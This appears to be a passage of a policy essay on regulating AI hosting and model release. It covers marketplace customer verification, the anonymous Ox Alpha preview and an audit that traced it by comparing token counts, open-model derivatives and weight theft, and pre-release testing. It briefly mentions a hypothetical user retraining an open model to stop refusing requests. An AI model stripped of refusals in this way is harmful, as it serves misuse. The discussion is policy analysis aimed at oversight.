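A customer of a marketplace such as OpenRouter has an account with the marketplace, which passes requests on to a host that may know nothing about the person. The simplest division of responsibility is for the marketplace to verify the customer and for the host to refuse requests that arrive without confirmation. The confirmation could be a code, like OpenAI's safety identifier, so the host would never need the customer's name. When a cloud firm only rents out machines, its tenant runs the model, so the tenant should verify any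 users it serves.

Hosts are unlikely to check customers' identities unless a law requires it. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition pushes hosts' prices towards the cost of computing, which leaves little money for checks, and a host that demanded a passport would lose customers to one that did not.

A duty on every host of every model would still be a mistake. It would require a company hosting a te reo Māori speech model to check identification, but would not cover someone who published a model capable of helping with a bioweapon. The capability threshold avoids the first problem by limiting verification to models whose tested abilities justify it. The same threshold should apply to open and closed models, because otherwise customers who want to avoid OpenAI's check will choose an open model of equal ability on another company's servers. The duty would also work better for large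 models, since anyone refused access to a small one can download it to a laptop.

### Ox Alpha

The undisclosed developer of the free model Ox Alpha ran it and kept users' prompts but did not train on them, while OpenRouter only routed the requests, according to OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026). The coding tool OpenCode offered the same model and advertised that the model's unnamed provider retained no data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). Users therefore had two different promises about their data and did not know which company was responsible for keeping them.

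On August 26, six days after the model appeared, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash and published the weights. Until then, American programmers using it had no way of knowing that they were sending their code to a company on the US Entity List.

Most of the argument about registration concerns publishers of weights, but the case for naming the developer was stronger during the anonymous preview, before Z.ai published the weights. Preview users sent Z.ai everything they typed, whereas a company that downloads GLM-5.3-Flash can run it on its own machines and send Z.ai nothing. A rule for hosted services that only requires providers to identify their customers would not address this, because the preview's users needed to know who the provider was.

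A developer may have good reasons to preview a model anonymously, such as wanting opinions unaffected by its reputation. A rule could allow this if the marketplace held the provider's legal name, gave it to an authority on request, and told users which country their data went to and on what terms. Anonymous previews are rare, so this confidential register would list a few dozen companies at most.

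Outsiders worked out the answer without any register. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Yisen Xi compared Ox Alpha's published settings with those of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Only six had the same limits on input and output. Xi then sent identical texts to Ox Alpha and to candidate models and compared their token counts. Ox Alpha's count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's on every text, long or short. A constant difference suggests that both models split text in the same way and that Ox Alpha had a longer hidden instruction in front of each request. Three unrelated models seemed to match on short texts but not on long ones.

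By August 23 this evidence pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, while about 300 attempts by other people to make the model reveal its identity had failed. The whole audit would cost a few cents at normal prices. It can't replace disclosure, because it identifies a family of models but not the company that stores the prompts. One model in the study had also stayed anonymous for more than eight months.

The missing name was hardly an obstacle to applying a capability line. The developer Ben Davis tested Ox Alpha on ten programming tasks and scored it above 80%, then ran the full set and found it roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. Government testers could have measured its cyber skills the same way, and OpenRouter could have removed it if the results were alarming.

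### Derivatives and leaks

A line based on capability would be hard to apply to people like the imaginary nightheron7, who retrained an open model to stop refusing requests, because there are so many modified models to test. The Manhattan Institute reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face. At one a day, one person would need more than 600 years of work to test them all.

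Testers can avoid most of that by removing the original model's refusals and giving it some further training before they measure it. Their result then already covers what nightheron7 did. Only a derivative with substantial new abilities, such as one trained on specialised virology data, would need its own test. But nobody may know about that data unless the publisher mentions it. Requiring publishers to state the original model and the kind of further training would help, and a pseudonymous publisher could comply.

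Some harmful derivatives, such as the image model trained on one woman's photographs, would pass any capability test. The issue in such cases is identity rather than capability, so a narrow, confidential rule for models of real people makes sense even alongside a capability line.

Uploaders can also prepare before there are any weights to copy. While Ox Alpha's developer was still unknown, someone opened a Hugging Face page, *Ox Alpha*, for a compressed version of the model. They uploaded no weights but invited people to follow the page for updates.

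The service line fails completely if a thief posts the weights of a hosted model, because the company never published them and the thief will not register. Any exemption for "open" models would also have to specify whether it covered stolen ones. The capability line avoids that question because the model is as dangerous as it was on the company's servers, and platforms can use earlier tests to judge how urgently to remove it.

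The most useful identity checks would be on the staff and contractors who can reach the files, before any theft. The abandoned American rule of January 2025 included similar duties. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that, in most countries outside a favoured group, only companies based in that group could store the controlled weights, and their data centres had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and personnel. A similar duty at home would apply to a few laboratories and would not affect publishers.

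### A foreign laboratory's release

When a publisher is as well known as Moonshot, testing its models matters more than checking its identity. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and allowing only those that pass onto the US market. The Chinese government would have little reason to object to the principle of testing before release, since it already screens chatbots before they launch, though mainly for political content.

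American and British testers could assess Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights because the company announced the model and offered access to it first. If a lab released its weights without a hosted preview, anyone could download them before testers had begun.

It is harder to decide what to do after a model fails a test. MacCarthy would ban the model and enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud firms, which would probably keep it out of ordinary businesses. He compares the ban with gun laws, which governments enforce even though criminals evade them, but a model, unlike a gun, can be copied for free and sent abroad in an afternoon. The ban would at best delay the few people who would use a model for mass murder.

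Both MacCarthy and Amodei therefore want China to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it would serve China's interests too. The voluntary American framework can't secure China's participation. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

A line based on capability also needs a tester people trust. The American testing centre helped to assess Kimi K3 and has since changed its name. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million annual allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had recently brought the centre's staff into an informal reporting arrangement.

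Industry could do some of the testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. On December 1, Nvidia released a set of risk tests for AI models, developed with Microsoft and other partners. Nvidia profits when more people run open models and Anthropic profits when fewer do, so neither should decide what counts as a pass. A capability line could become as arbitrary as the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June if the government sets the threshold in secret and changes it under political pressure.
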